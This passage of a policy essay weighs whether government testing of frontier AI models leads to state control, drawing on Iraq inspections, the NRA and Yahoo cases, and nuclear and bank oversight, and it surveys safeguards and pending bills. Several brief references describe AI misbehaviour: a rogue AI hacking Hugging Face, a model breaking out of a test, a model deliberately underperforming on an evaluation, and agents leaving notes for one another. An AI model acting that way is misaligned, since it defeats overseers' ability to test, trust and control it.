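| New York's financial regulator, 2017–18 | Insurers' policies and conduct | Investigations, civil charges, referral to prosecutors | Allegedly pressed insurers to drop a gun-rights group |
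| US surveillance orders to Yahoo, 2007–08 | Messages of users abroad | Court orders backed by fines | Forced Yahoo to comply, then pressed other companies |
| Inspectors at US nuclear plants, since 1978 | Almost everything on site | Licensing, and emergency powers to run plants | Enforced safety rules |
| US bank examiners, since the 1860s | Banks' books and internal records | Penalties, and closure of failing banks | Supervised banks, and took over some that failed |
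| UK AI Security Institute, since 2023 | Unreleased AI models | No veto over releases | Tested models, and gave intelligence agencies access to one |
| US order on AI, 2023–25 | Reports on training and safety tests | Export controls | Collected reports until the next president revoked the order |

### Spying through weapons inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could enter Iraqi sites and monitor some by camera. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts and much of its equipment from governments, including the United States, which had its own reasons for wanting information about Saddam Hussein's forces.

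Iraq was hiding weapons material, so the inspectors started eavesdropping on the security units that hid it. Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply radio scanners, according to Time. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks until their chiefs began to worry, by late 1997, that an Iraqi search would expose them.

At UNSCOM's request, the United States also installed equipment to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It shared the parts about disarmament with UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites newspaper reports, based on sources in the UN secretary-general's office, that information gained through UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air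 strikes.

In another operation, in 1996, American technicians installed a system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that the technicians hid antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM reportedly didn't know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with its mandate. According to CBS News, Ritter also claimed that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized it, but he didn't offer proof of everything he said.

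The Clinton administration had a reasonable defense of the interceptions that UNSCOM had asked for. UN resolutions called on governments to help with intelligence, and the Iraqi units guarding the weapons also guarded Saddam, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about him. This defense doesn't cover hidden antennas that UNSCOM didn't know about.

Iraq had already banned the inspections in August 1998, months before most of the spying reports appeared, so the reports didn't cause it to end them. But the reports made it harder to defend UNSCOM against governments that wanted to abolish it. A UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. Butler and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, worried that the affair would make other countries less willing to accept inspectors.

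The United States was hostile to Iraq before the inspections began and could have bombed it without them. Access at most helped it choose targets. AI companies have more reason to worry that one organization had permission to look and another benefited. A developer that trusts a civilian tester also has to trust whoever supplies the tester's staff and computers.

### The New York insurance case

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers in the state. In 2017, after a tip from a gun-control group, she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. Her investigators found violations, including a policy that covered gun owners for intentional crimes, coverage that New York law forbids.

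The NRA accused Vullo of using these powers to punish it for its political views. According to its complaint, as summarized in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London in February 2018 and told them she favored gun control. She allegedly said her department would be less interested in pursuing violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back its NRA business. Lloyd's and two other companies later paid multimillion-dollar fines and promised not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance, even if it was lawful.

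If the complaint is accurate, Vullo could offer to overlook Lloyd's other violations because she knew about them. The same could happen after an AI review. Suppose officials testing a model discovered that its developer had broken an unrelated export rule. They could hint that they would ignore the violation if the company dropped a customer the administration disliked, and the public would see only a business decision.

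The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in May 2024 that officials may not coerce companies into punishing someone else's speech, and that the NRA had plausibly accused Vullo of doing so. The Court did not find that she had done it, because courts assume at that stage of a case that the complaint's factual claims are true. Bloomberg Law's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court’s Narrow NRA Ruling* (2024) noted that the decision still left regulators wide latitude.

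The NRA's victory didn't bring it any money. In July 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018 for Vullo to know that her conduct was illegal (ABA Banking Journal, *Second Circuit dismisses NRA's free speech lawsuit against New York official*, 2025). When the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal on February 23, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*), eight years had passed since the meeting with Lloyd's and no jury had heard the evidence.

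A regulator who did the same now would find it harder to claim the law was unclear. Companies can also ask a court to stop officials instead of seeking damages, as Anthropic did successfully in California. But a company has to be willing to sue, and Lloyd's settled. The NRA could sue only because it learned what had allegedly happened between the regulator and the insurers.

### The fines threatened against Yahoo

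In 2007 Congress passed a temporary law that let the government order communications companies to help it monitor people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without getting an ordinary warrant. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated its customers' constitutional rights. On April 25, 2008, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ruled that the orders were lawful.

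Yahoo asked the court to let it delay compliance while it appealed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day if Yahoo kept refusing, doubling every week. At that rate, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and about $7.2 billion after 12 weeks, more than its 2007 revenue. The appeals court didn't rule until August 22, so Yahoo couldn't realistically have kept refusing until then. The lower court denied Yahoo's request, and Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

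Yahoo lost its appeal, and The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reported that the government used the ruling to press other companies to comply. Google, AOL and Skype were among the companies that supplied data to PRISM, the NSA program that Yahoo also joined. The public could read an edited version of the appeals ruling starting in January 2009, but officials didn't declassify Yahoo's name until 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance.

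The Yahoo case shows how a government can compel a large company to give access and then use that company's defeat against its competitors. Officials wanted the access for surveillance from the start and did not divert it from another purpose, nor did they try to run Yahoo's business. Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, argued that delay would harm the country because the messages were ones "to which only Yahoo has access", according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014). Officials could make much the same argument about an internal model that only its developer can run.

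Because the orders to Yahoo were compulsory, the company could challenge them before a judge. The voluntary review of AI models doesn't provide that option. The appeals court upheld the orders partly because the government had rules on whom it could target and how long it could keep information about Americans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In July 2008, while the appeal was pending, Congress replaced the temporary law with one that required the surveillance court to approve more of those rules. The judges met in secret and sided with the government, but they could have ruled against it. An AI developer that disagrees with officials under the June 2026 order can't take the dispute to a judge unless it can sue under a contract or another law.

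### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

Among these cases, the most intrusive long-running access is at American nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a civilian regulator, has kept its own inspectors at the plants since 1978, and each plant now has at least two. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch repairs and ask staff about safety concerns, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program*.

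Federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at nuclear plants "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees. The plant must provide a private office rent-free, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The closest equivalent in AI would be an official with a desk at OpenAI and an employee's login, who could look at a training run without notice.

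The NRC also has legal powers that go well beyond inspection. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* lets the NRC enter a licensed plant and operate it. Under the U.S. Code's *Continued operation of facilities*, it can order the takeover of a plant whose license it has revoked if the public needs the plant to keep running. In both cases the government must pay compensation. According to an older NRC paper, the agency had never used these powers and had no money set aside for compensation. It doesn't appear to have used them since.

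Inspection of these plants has recently become lighter, although they would be likely candidates for a takeover if access and legal authority were enough to produce one. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved changes that will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38% (*NRC Adopts Leaner, More Risk-Focused Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026), though each plant will keep at least two inspectors. A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly studied the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight.

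One reason for the restraint is probably that the inspectors have little use for what they see. A logbook helps them judge whether a plant is safe, but it doesn't generate electricity or help the military. Congress had also split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which until 1975 made nuclear weapons and both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress gave the regulation to the NRC and the weapons work to another agency. The opposite danger is that inspectors become too friendly with the company, so the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from socializing with employees there.

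Companies needed a license to run a nuclear reactor long before the first resident inspector arrived, and they still do, so nuclear power isn't an example of access without control. It does show that a government can combine close inspection with heavy regulation for decades without taking the plants from their owners. But because licensing came first, we can't infer that inspectors could enter an unlicensed industry without the government later requiring licenses.

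### Bank examiners and AI testers

Federal examiners have examined the records of private American banks since the 1860s, and at the largest banks some work on site full-time. They can see loans, internal models and board minutes. American banks are still mostly private. The main exceptions came when banks failed or the whole system was in danger. The government took about 80% of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, after a run in 1984, and it bought shares in about 700 banks during the financial crisis that began in 2008. It later sold nearly all of these holdings. Examiners' reports may have helped officials decide which banks to save, but the government stepped in because of the crises.

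Bank supervision also shows a danger of secrecy. Regulators normally bar a bank from publishing the rating its examiners give it, so the bank can't easily ask outsiders whether a bad rating was fair. An AI company that receives a classified assessment of its model would have the same problem.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models since soon after the government set it up in 2023. It relies on developers' cooperation and can't block a release. The British government hasn't taken over any developer it tests, but this is weak evidence of restraint because it would find seizing them very hard. Most are American companies, and even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to one.

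The institute's record is better evidence about who ends up with access. British intelligence agencies got Mythos through the institute, so a developer that considered only the institute's own weak powers would have misjudged who might use its model.

Governments can also lose the access they gain. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests and large computing clusters, and the Commerce Department had begun drafting permanent reporting rules when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Cairo Review argues that the order was a step toward soft nationalization because it made exceptional government visibility into frontier AI seem normal. No developer is publicly known to have lost control of a model because of what it reported.

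One possible counterexample is the export controls on closed model weights, which the same department issued a week before the revocation. They used the reporting order's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which could suggest that the reports led to the restrictions. But officials could have chosen that number without reading any company's report, and the export rule's wider purpose was to limit foreign access to advanced chips and models.

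### Control before access

The American government built the nuclear industry, so it didn't need inspections to take control of it. During the Second World War, it paid for the Manhattan Project and hired private companies as contractors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made a civilian commission the owner of nearly all facilities for making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The act also made information about nuclear weapons secret by law, and officials have interpreted this to include the work of private individuals who were never given government secrets. The government has no comparable power over AI research, so Congress would have to create one.

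A 1954 law later let private companies own reactors under license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. Inspection partly replaced ownership, because the state could let companies run reactors once it had a way to check on them. AI developers fear the opposite order, in which inspection leads to state control. Because the nuclear monopoly came before private ownership, it is also a poor model for how a government might acquire an industry that private investors built.

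China is the better example of control that doesn't depend on a particular inspection program. In mid-2026, the Cairo Review described how Beijing can direct AI companies without owning them. Companies must register their models, and officials can order cybersecurity reviews, decide who gets state computing power, give informal instructions and arrange partnerships with state-owned firms. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to nationalize these companies because it can already direct them.

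Beijing also has reasons to limit its control over AI laboratories. A laboratory that had to wait for bureaucrats' approval could lose its best engineers and fall behind, even with plenty of state computers. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed private firms' important place in the system. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its weapons industry, whereas Anthropic has had engineers working inside the NSA. Outsiders might not find such evidence even if it existed, but on this account China has made less visible military use of its laboratories than the United States has, despite having more control over them.

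Beijing might take tougher measures if a laboratory became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a war over Taiwan looked likely. Even then, according to the Cairo Review, it would probably tighten licensing and compel laboratories to give the government access before any formal takeover. So in China, more government access would probably result from government control, as it did for Anthropic after the June export order.

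A review program that American officials regard as a modest safety measure could also increase state control in China. Chinese analysts already cite Anthropic's work with the NSA and its dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Washington won't let a company's principles override national security. If Beijing concludes that American laboratories are part of a military project, it has more reason to tighten its control over Chinese ones.

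Ownership can also give a government control through voting rights, without access to confidential information. R Street, which opposes government shareholdings, describes how France spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%. France used the extra votes to block a resolution that Renault's board supported. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

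### Why AI may turn out differently

These cases are not a random sample, because scandals attract journalists and lawsuits, while a program in which inspectors do their jobs for 40 years attracts almost no attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials abuse 10 out of 1,000 inspection programs. If eight of those 10 and five of the other 990 become famous, someone who looks only at famous programs will find abuse in eight out of 13, or 62%, when the true rate is 1%. Secrecy, however, makes abuse look rarer than it is. Yahoo's role stayed hidden for five years, and other abuses may never have come out.

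The cases suggest that trouble is more likely when officials, or someone working alongside them, have another use for what they learn. American intelligence agencies wanted Iraqi military messages, and Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken the NRA. The power to punish doesn't seem to be enough to cause trouble, since nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have it too.

American AI oversight in 2026 has both features. The Commerce Department tests models and can also restrict their export, so it could offer leniency in exchange for concessions, as New York's regulator allegedly did. The NSA helps decide which models the government reviews and also uses such models against foreign networks, so it has a motive similar to that of the agencies behind the spying in Iraq. Neither agency has to use its access this way, but the nuclear and banking records would be more reassuring about AI if the testers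 had no other use for the models.

Government access to AI models differs from nuclear inspection and bank examination mainly because model weights are easy to copy. A nuclear inspector who wanted a reactor would need the site, the fuel and several hundred trained staff, and a bank examiner who reads a list of loans doesn't acquire them. An official who copies a model's weights gets most of what the model can do, and the company still has its original. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with the weights can use a model on its own terms, whatever happens to the company or its policies.

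Grogan's argument is strongest for a task that a government can finish quickly, such as searching foreign networks for flaws. It is weaker over several years, because a copied model becomes outdated and the government would need the company, or another like it, to build the next one. That need gives officials a reason to leave the company in private hands, but it doesn't discourage them from copying its current model.

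Banks and power plants stayed private, but that is weak evidence that a government wouldn't copy a model, because officials could take everything they wanted from a developer without owning any of it. The level of access therefore matters more in AI than it did at a power plant. An official who watches a supervised test is in much the same position as a nuclear inspector reading a logbook. One who holds the weights is closer to the American agencies that kept Iraq's intercepted messages, and the company might never find out what that official did with the weights.

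## Whether oversight can let officials see without letting them take

Other officials may want to use an AI model, unlike a nuclear plant's logbook. A government can still limit who sees the model, what they may do with what they learn, and how much information they can take away.

### Who does the testing

The most obvious safeguard is to have models tested by a civilian body that is separate from the agencies that would use them in operations. An intelligence officer who never takes part in the tests can't use them to learn that a model is useful, or keep access to it afterwards. The White House was considering something close to the opposite in May 2026. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Defense One, it had proposed putting an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community, and Commerce Department officials were resisting the proposal.

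Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors.

The separation between civilian testers and intelligence agencies tends to break down when they share staff and computers. Civilian testers need hacking experts, many of whom work for intelligence agencies, and both the British institute and CAISI already involve other parts of government. A stricter rule could let an NSA expert help write the test questions but bar them from using the model. But a president could order the civilian body to share its access unless a law prevented it.

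Keeping out the military also doesn't separate testing from punishment, since CAISI's parent department controls exports.

### Putting an intermediary in between

American aviation has used an intermediary for 50 years. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details before passing on the safety lessons. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

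An AI intermediary could go without enforcement power, as NASA does, more easily than it could keep its sources anonymous. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so a report that doesn't name the pilot could come from almost anyone. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so if an intermediary told officials that an unnamed company's internal model could now attack power grids, they would have very few companies to suspect.

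The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another layer would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable. But the Department of Defense would choose the assessors and already sponsors the centers the federation names, so they would not be independent of the military.

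Its second proposal, public criteria for trusted partners, would do more to limit favoritism. NIST would write the criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA. An organization that officials rejected could then compare itself with one they accepted.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a private intermediary, an independent verification organization licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The organization would examine the company's safety practices, including its internal use of models, and report at least every six months.

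Despite this apparent barrier between officials and the company, the under secretary and the attorney general could demand the unredacted report and all supporting materials. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. If the supporting materials included source code or measurements of a model's internals, the government could obtain them without visiting the developer.

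The licensing rules would also encourage caution. A verification organization would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Like an official reviewing a release, it would therefore be safest reporting every doubt.

### Several overseers

Another approach is to have several institutions watch the same program, so that none can misuse it without the others noticing. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes this for the government's own use of AI. Agencies would have to log that use and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to congressional committees or to a court like the one that approves foreign surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies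 for Congress, would get more capacity to examine national security programs. Whistleblowers in secret programs could speak to Congress.

These proposals matter for access because enforcing a limit on a tester requires seeing what the rest of the government does. If an agency promises to use a model only for a safety review, the developer can watch the review but can't see whether another office later uses the same technique against a foreign network. Only an overseer inside the government could check that.

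Overseers can fail even when they have legal authority. Forethought says that legislatures often lack access and capacity, and that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any record of how officials use a model. A committee with the right to ask questions might not know which ones to ask. Each added overseer is also another person who could leak a developer's secrets.

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive confidential reports and sue over violations. That would create a check outside Washington, since a president can't fire a state official. But states have their own aims and may put new pressure on the developer. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

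### Purpose limits in existing law

A purpose limit is meant to restrict what officials do after the review. The United States already has two such limits for information that companies share about threats to their systems.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, protects information that companies voluntarily submit about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. Officials generally may not use it for other purposes without the company's written consent, but they may use it to prosecute crimes and give it to Congress. An employee who knowingly leaks it can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

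The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers signs of a cyberattack, such as samples of malicious code, that companies share with the government. The government may use this information for cybersecurity and a few other listed purposes, but not to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. It may also use the information to help write new cybersecurity rules, so what a company shares can still lead to regulation.

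The 2015 law's main problem is that it keeps expiring. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since relied on short extensions. The first lapse ended the restrictions on using new information for regulation, and a legal update on Mondaq, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, warned that companies might share less as a result. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the current extension runs only until December 11, 2026. Banks and utilities want the law renewed through 2035, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) says Senator Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech.

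Neither law clearly covers the design of an AI model or the results of its tests, so Congress would have to write a new purpose limit. The FRONTIER Act doesn't contain one. It would restrict developers' risk reports to staff with "a specific need to know", which limits who reads a report but not what they do with it. An NSA officer could meet that standard by needing the information in order to use the model.

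A limit on the purposes for which officials may use what they learn has to be narrower than "national security," which would cover both fixing a flaw and exploiting it. Even a well-written limit is hard to enforce, because officials could use a review to learn what to look for and then obtain the same information another way. In criminal law, when prosecutors force someone to testify in return for immunity and later charge that person, *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) requires them to prove that their evidence came from a source independent of the testimony. An AI law could similarly require an agency that penalized a developer soon after testing its model to show that it hadn't relied on the test.

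### Written terms

A developer can get some protection without waiting for Congress by signing an agreement with the agency before the first test. The agreement can name the permitted purpose, the people who may see the results, the date by which the agency must delete them and the compensation for a breach. Executive Order 14409 requires confidentiality but leaves the details to agencies, so a developer that wants these terms has to negotiate them. The wording is especially important because, under *Monsanto*, an explicit promise can give the developer a claim for compensation over later misuse.

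The agreement also has to deal with secrecy. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from judging a contractor's otherwise valid defense, the court should generally leave both sides where they were. If an agency secretly used a developer's method in a hacking operation, the government might argue that hearing the case would expose the operation. A clause sending disputes first to an arbitrator with the necessary clearances could reduce this risk, though the agency might refuse it.

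### Rules for restricting a model

Confidentiality terms don't stop the government from delaying a release. Adam Conner's proposal for the Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whichever law officials used. One abuse he has in mind is a president blocking one company's model while allowing the release of another from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

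Public notice would make that kind of favoritism easier to spot, and judicial review would make officials give reasons that a judge could test. The congressional override is weaker than it sounds, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress generally can't cancel an executive action without passing a law. A president who had restricted a model would presumably veto a bill to lift the restriction, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A better rule would make restrictions expire after a fixed time unless Congress voted to continue them.

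Two bills from July 2026 would put some of these ideas into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill that followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack.

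| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | After an incident, such as loss of control |
| Internal models | Covered | Unclear |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated |
| Telling Congress | Within three days | A report, with no deadline |
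| Publication | Final orders | Not required |
| Court review | Final orders only | Petition within 60 days |
| Top fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act has the stronger protections. A company could ask for a hearing, see the information behind the order, and make the secretary prove that adequate evidence supported it. But the secretary could first issue, without public notice, a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which courts could review only on constitutional grounds. That is longer than the 18 days the June export order kept Fable 5 offline. The secretary could also renew a final order every 90 days without limit, if each renewal was based on a new finding.

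Its most ambitious clause would make this process the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed on that ground. But the clause wouldn't cover restrictions imposed for other reasons. The June export order cited foreign military intelligence, and officials could do so again and argue that the clause didn't apply.

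The AI Kill Switch Act is more open-ended. A company could ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force during the review, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The bill defines a covered company partly by whether it offers the technology to others, so it's unclear how far the bill reaches purely internal models. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so lawyers could argue over whether the bill covers a model that broke out of a test.

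Supporters want these powers in place before officials need them. One quoted by Rep. Lieu's office praised the sponsors for "confronting this before a crisis forces the question". The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the objection that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The bill would require the company to preserve the model's weights after a shutdown order and let officials inspect the site, but it has no provision on copying the weights or using them for another purpose. A shutdown order could therefore lead to officials obtaining the weights, the deepest kind of access.

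Neither bill would have covered the limited launch of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a request and there was no order to publish, send to Congress or challenge in court. If formal orders become slow and public, officials will have more reason to rely on quiet requests. A disclosure rule would have to cover requests as well, for example by requiring officials to put any request to delay or limit a model in writing and send a copy to Congress.

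Neither bill has become law. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, none of the bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). All three bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Forethought suggests using the annual defense and intelligence bills instead, since Congress has to pass those every year.

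### Keeping the model on the developer's machines

Technical safeguards can work even if officials break their promises. The simplest is to test the model on the developer's premises, where officials question it under supervision and never receive the weights. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. If the testing room's connection could send out only one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model over it would take about five and a half years.

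This protects the weights much better than it protects what the model can do. Officials would still leave with the model's answers, and one might contain a working attack. They could also remember a training method they saw on a screen. They might bring equipment with undisclosed functions, as American technicians reportedly did with hidden antennas during the Iraq inspections. The developer should therefore supply the computers or examine any that visitors bring.

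Officials also need to keep their classified test questions secret from the developer. A developer that watches officials type the questions learns what the government is worried about, and could train its next model to do well on them.

A shared log can settle some later disputes about what officials asked a model. The system records each question and answer and computes a short fingerprint of the record, which changes if anyone alters even a single character. Both sides keep the fingerprints, so neither can rewrite the record unnoticed. If the questions are classified, a trusted third party can hold the full text and open it only in a dispute. A log could prove that officials asked 300 questions about industrial control systems during what they had called a test of biological risks, but it couldn't show what they did with the answers afterward.

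### A test with only one answer

Nuclear arms control offers a more radical idea. Inspectors who verify disarmament need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal how to build one. An information barrier solves this by putting the detector and a computer inside a sealed device. The computer compares the measurements with agreed limits, such as a limit on the ratio of two forms of plutonium, and turns on a green or red light without showing anyone the measurements.

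The United States and Russia worked on such devices with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. The country that owns the warhead fears that the device secretly stores the measurements, while the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to give a passing result every time. One remedy is to build several identical devices and choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

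In an AI version, officials might want to know whether an internal model can solve at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks, which both sides define as the danger threshold. The officials load the tasks into a sealed part of the developer's data center, and the developer loads the model. The system runs the tasks, counts the successes, displays "yes" or "no", and erases everything else. The developer never sees the classified tasks, and the officials never see the model or its answers.

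A yes-or-no answer protects the company's secrets because it contains at most one bit, while the two terabytes of weights contain 16 trillion. Nobody could rebuild the model from that answer, or even learn which tasks it had solved.

But officials learn from the answer which company to press. Suppose they think that each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of having such a model, and that the test is always right. After one company's "yes", their estimate for that company rises from 20% to 100%. They can then send it an export letter, demand priority use or ask it to delay the release. From a "no", they learn which company to leave alone. If the test is voluntary, they may interpret a refusal as a "yes".

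The two sides could hide the company's identity by having the system report only whether at least one of the five models had passed the threshold. Before the test, the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the answer is "yes", the estimate for any one company rises only from 20% to about 30% (0.2 ÷ 0.67). Officials would know that a model had passed the threshold and could warn hospitals or ask Congress to act, but they couldn't single out the developer or help it secure the model, which might be the most urgent job.

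Repeated questions would also weaken the protection. If officials could choose a new threshold each time, they would need at most seven yes-or-no answers to find a model's exact score out of 100, because seven answers can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. By asking about other abilities too, they could build a detailed profile of the model. Both sides therefore have to agree in advance on the number of questions, and preferably on what happens after a "yes". For example, a "yes" could require the developer to tighten its security within a week, and an intermediary could tell officials only if the developer failed to do so.

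### Better audits expose more

A test that returns a single answer can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. The developer might load a model weaker than its best, or the model might deliberately do poorly. A fingerprint of the weights can show that the developer tested the same model it later released, but it can't show that the developer has no stronger one. An auditor would need records of computing use and interviews with staff to find that out. Only someone reading internal records would have noticed OpenAI's agents leaving notes for one another.

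The deeper an audit goes, the more the auditor could leak or misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of internal models have a dangerous ability. A shallow audit finds half of those and has a 1% chance of exposing a model's secrets, while a deep audit finds 90% and has a 5% chance. For every 100 models, the deep audit finds four more dangerous ones and causes four more leaks on average. The deep audit is worthwhile if finding a dangerous ability prevents more harm than an average leak causes.

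People can reasonably disagree about whether an audit is worth the risk of a leak because they don't bear the same losses. The public gets most of the benefit when an auditor finds a dangerous ability, while the company suffers most when a trade secret leaks. If the weights of a dangerous model leak, everyone could be worse off.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict some auditors more than others. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety rules, but they could require the auditors to work on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The verification organizations that check the largest developers would get broader access, and developers could protect their secrets only with reasonable and narrowly tailored rules. The organization's report would have to describe any important limit on what it saw, so that readers could distinguish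 a clean result from an audit that never reached the relevant records.

The balance also depends on who carries out the inspection. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security programs in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four ways to improve security at AI developers. Government inspection backed by law would provide the most security and reach every high-risk developer, but it would burden companies the most. An industry-run certificate would burden them less but probably provide less security. None of the four did well on both security and cost.

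A sensible compromise is to keep routine checks shallow and allow deeper ones only for a stated reason, such as a failed test, a serious incident or evidence of an undeclared model. An intermediary would do the deeper checks on the developer's premises and give officials its conclusions rather than its working papers. That would leave fewer chances for anyone to copy something valuable. But it would also miss some dangers that give no early sign, and officials would have to trust the intermediary's judgment.

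### Which safeguards stop which kinds of leverage

The table below rates each safeguard against five ways a government could gain or use power over a developer. "Strong" means the safeguard would stop most attempts if it worked as designed, and "partial" means it would hinder attempts or make them easier to detect. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried most of these safeguards on frontier AI.

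Copying is the easiest to prevent, because a developer can keep the weights on its own machines. Priority use is harder to prevent, because an agency that knows what a model can do can demand to use it without having a copy. Punishment includes canceled contracts, export letters and investigations into unrelated matters. A purpose limit helps only when officials use something they learned in the review.

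The safeguards protect least against government shareholding, which can come about through a purchase, a deal or a law. That would need a separate rule, such as one barring any agency that manages shares in a developer from testing or restricting models. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report their major owners, but the threshold is 5% for a privately held company and 50% for a publicly traded one. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so it wouldn't have to report a 5% government stake.

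| Safeguard | Copying | Priority use | Release veto | Punishment | Shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
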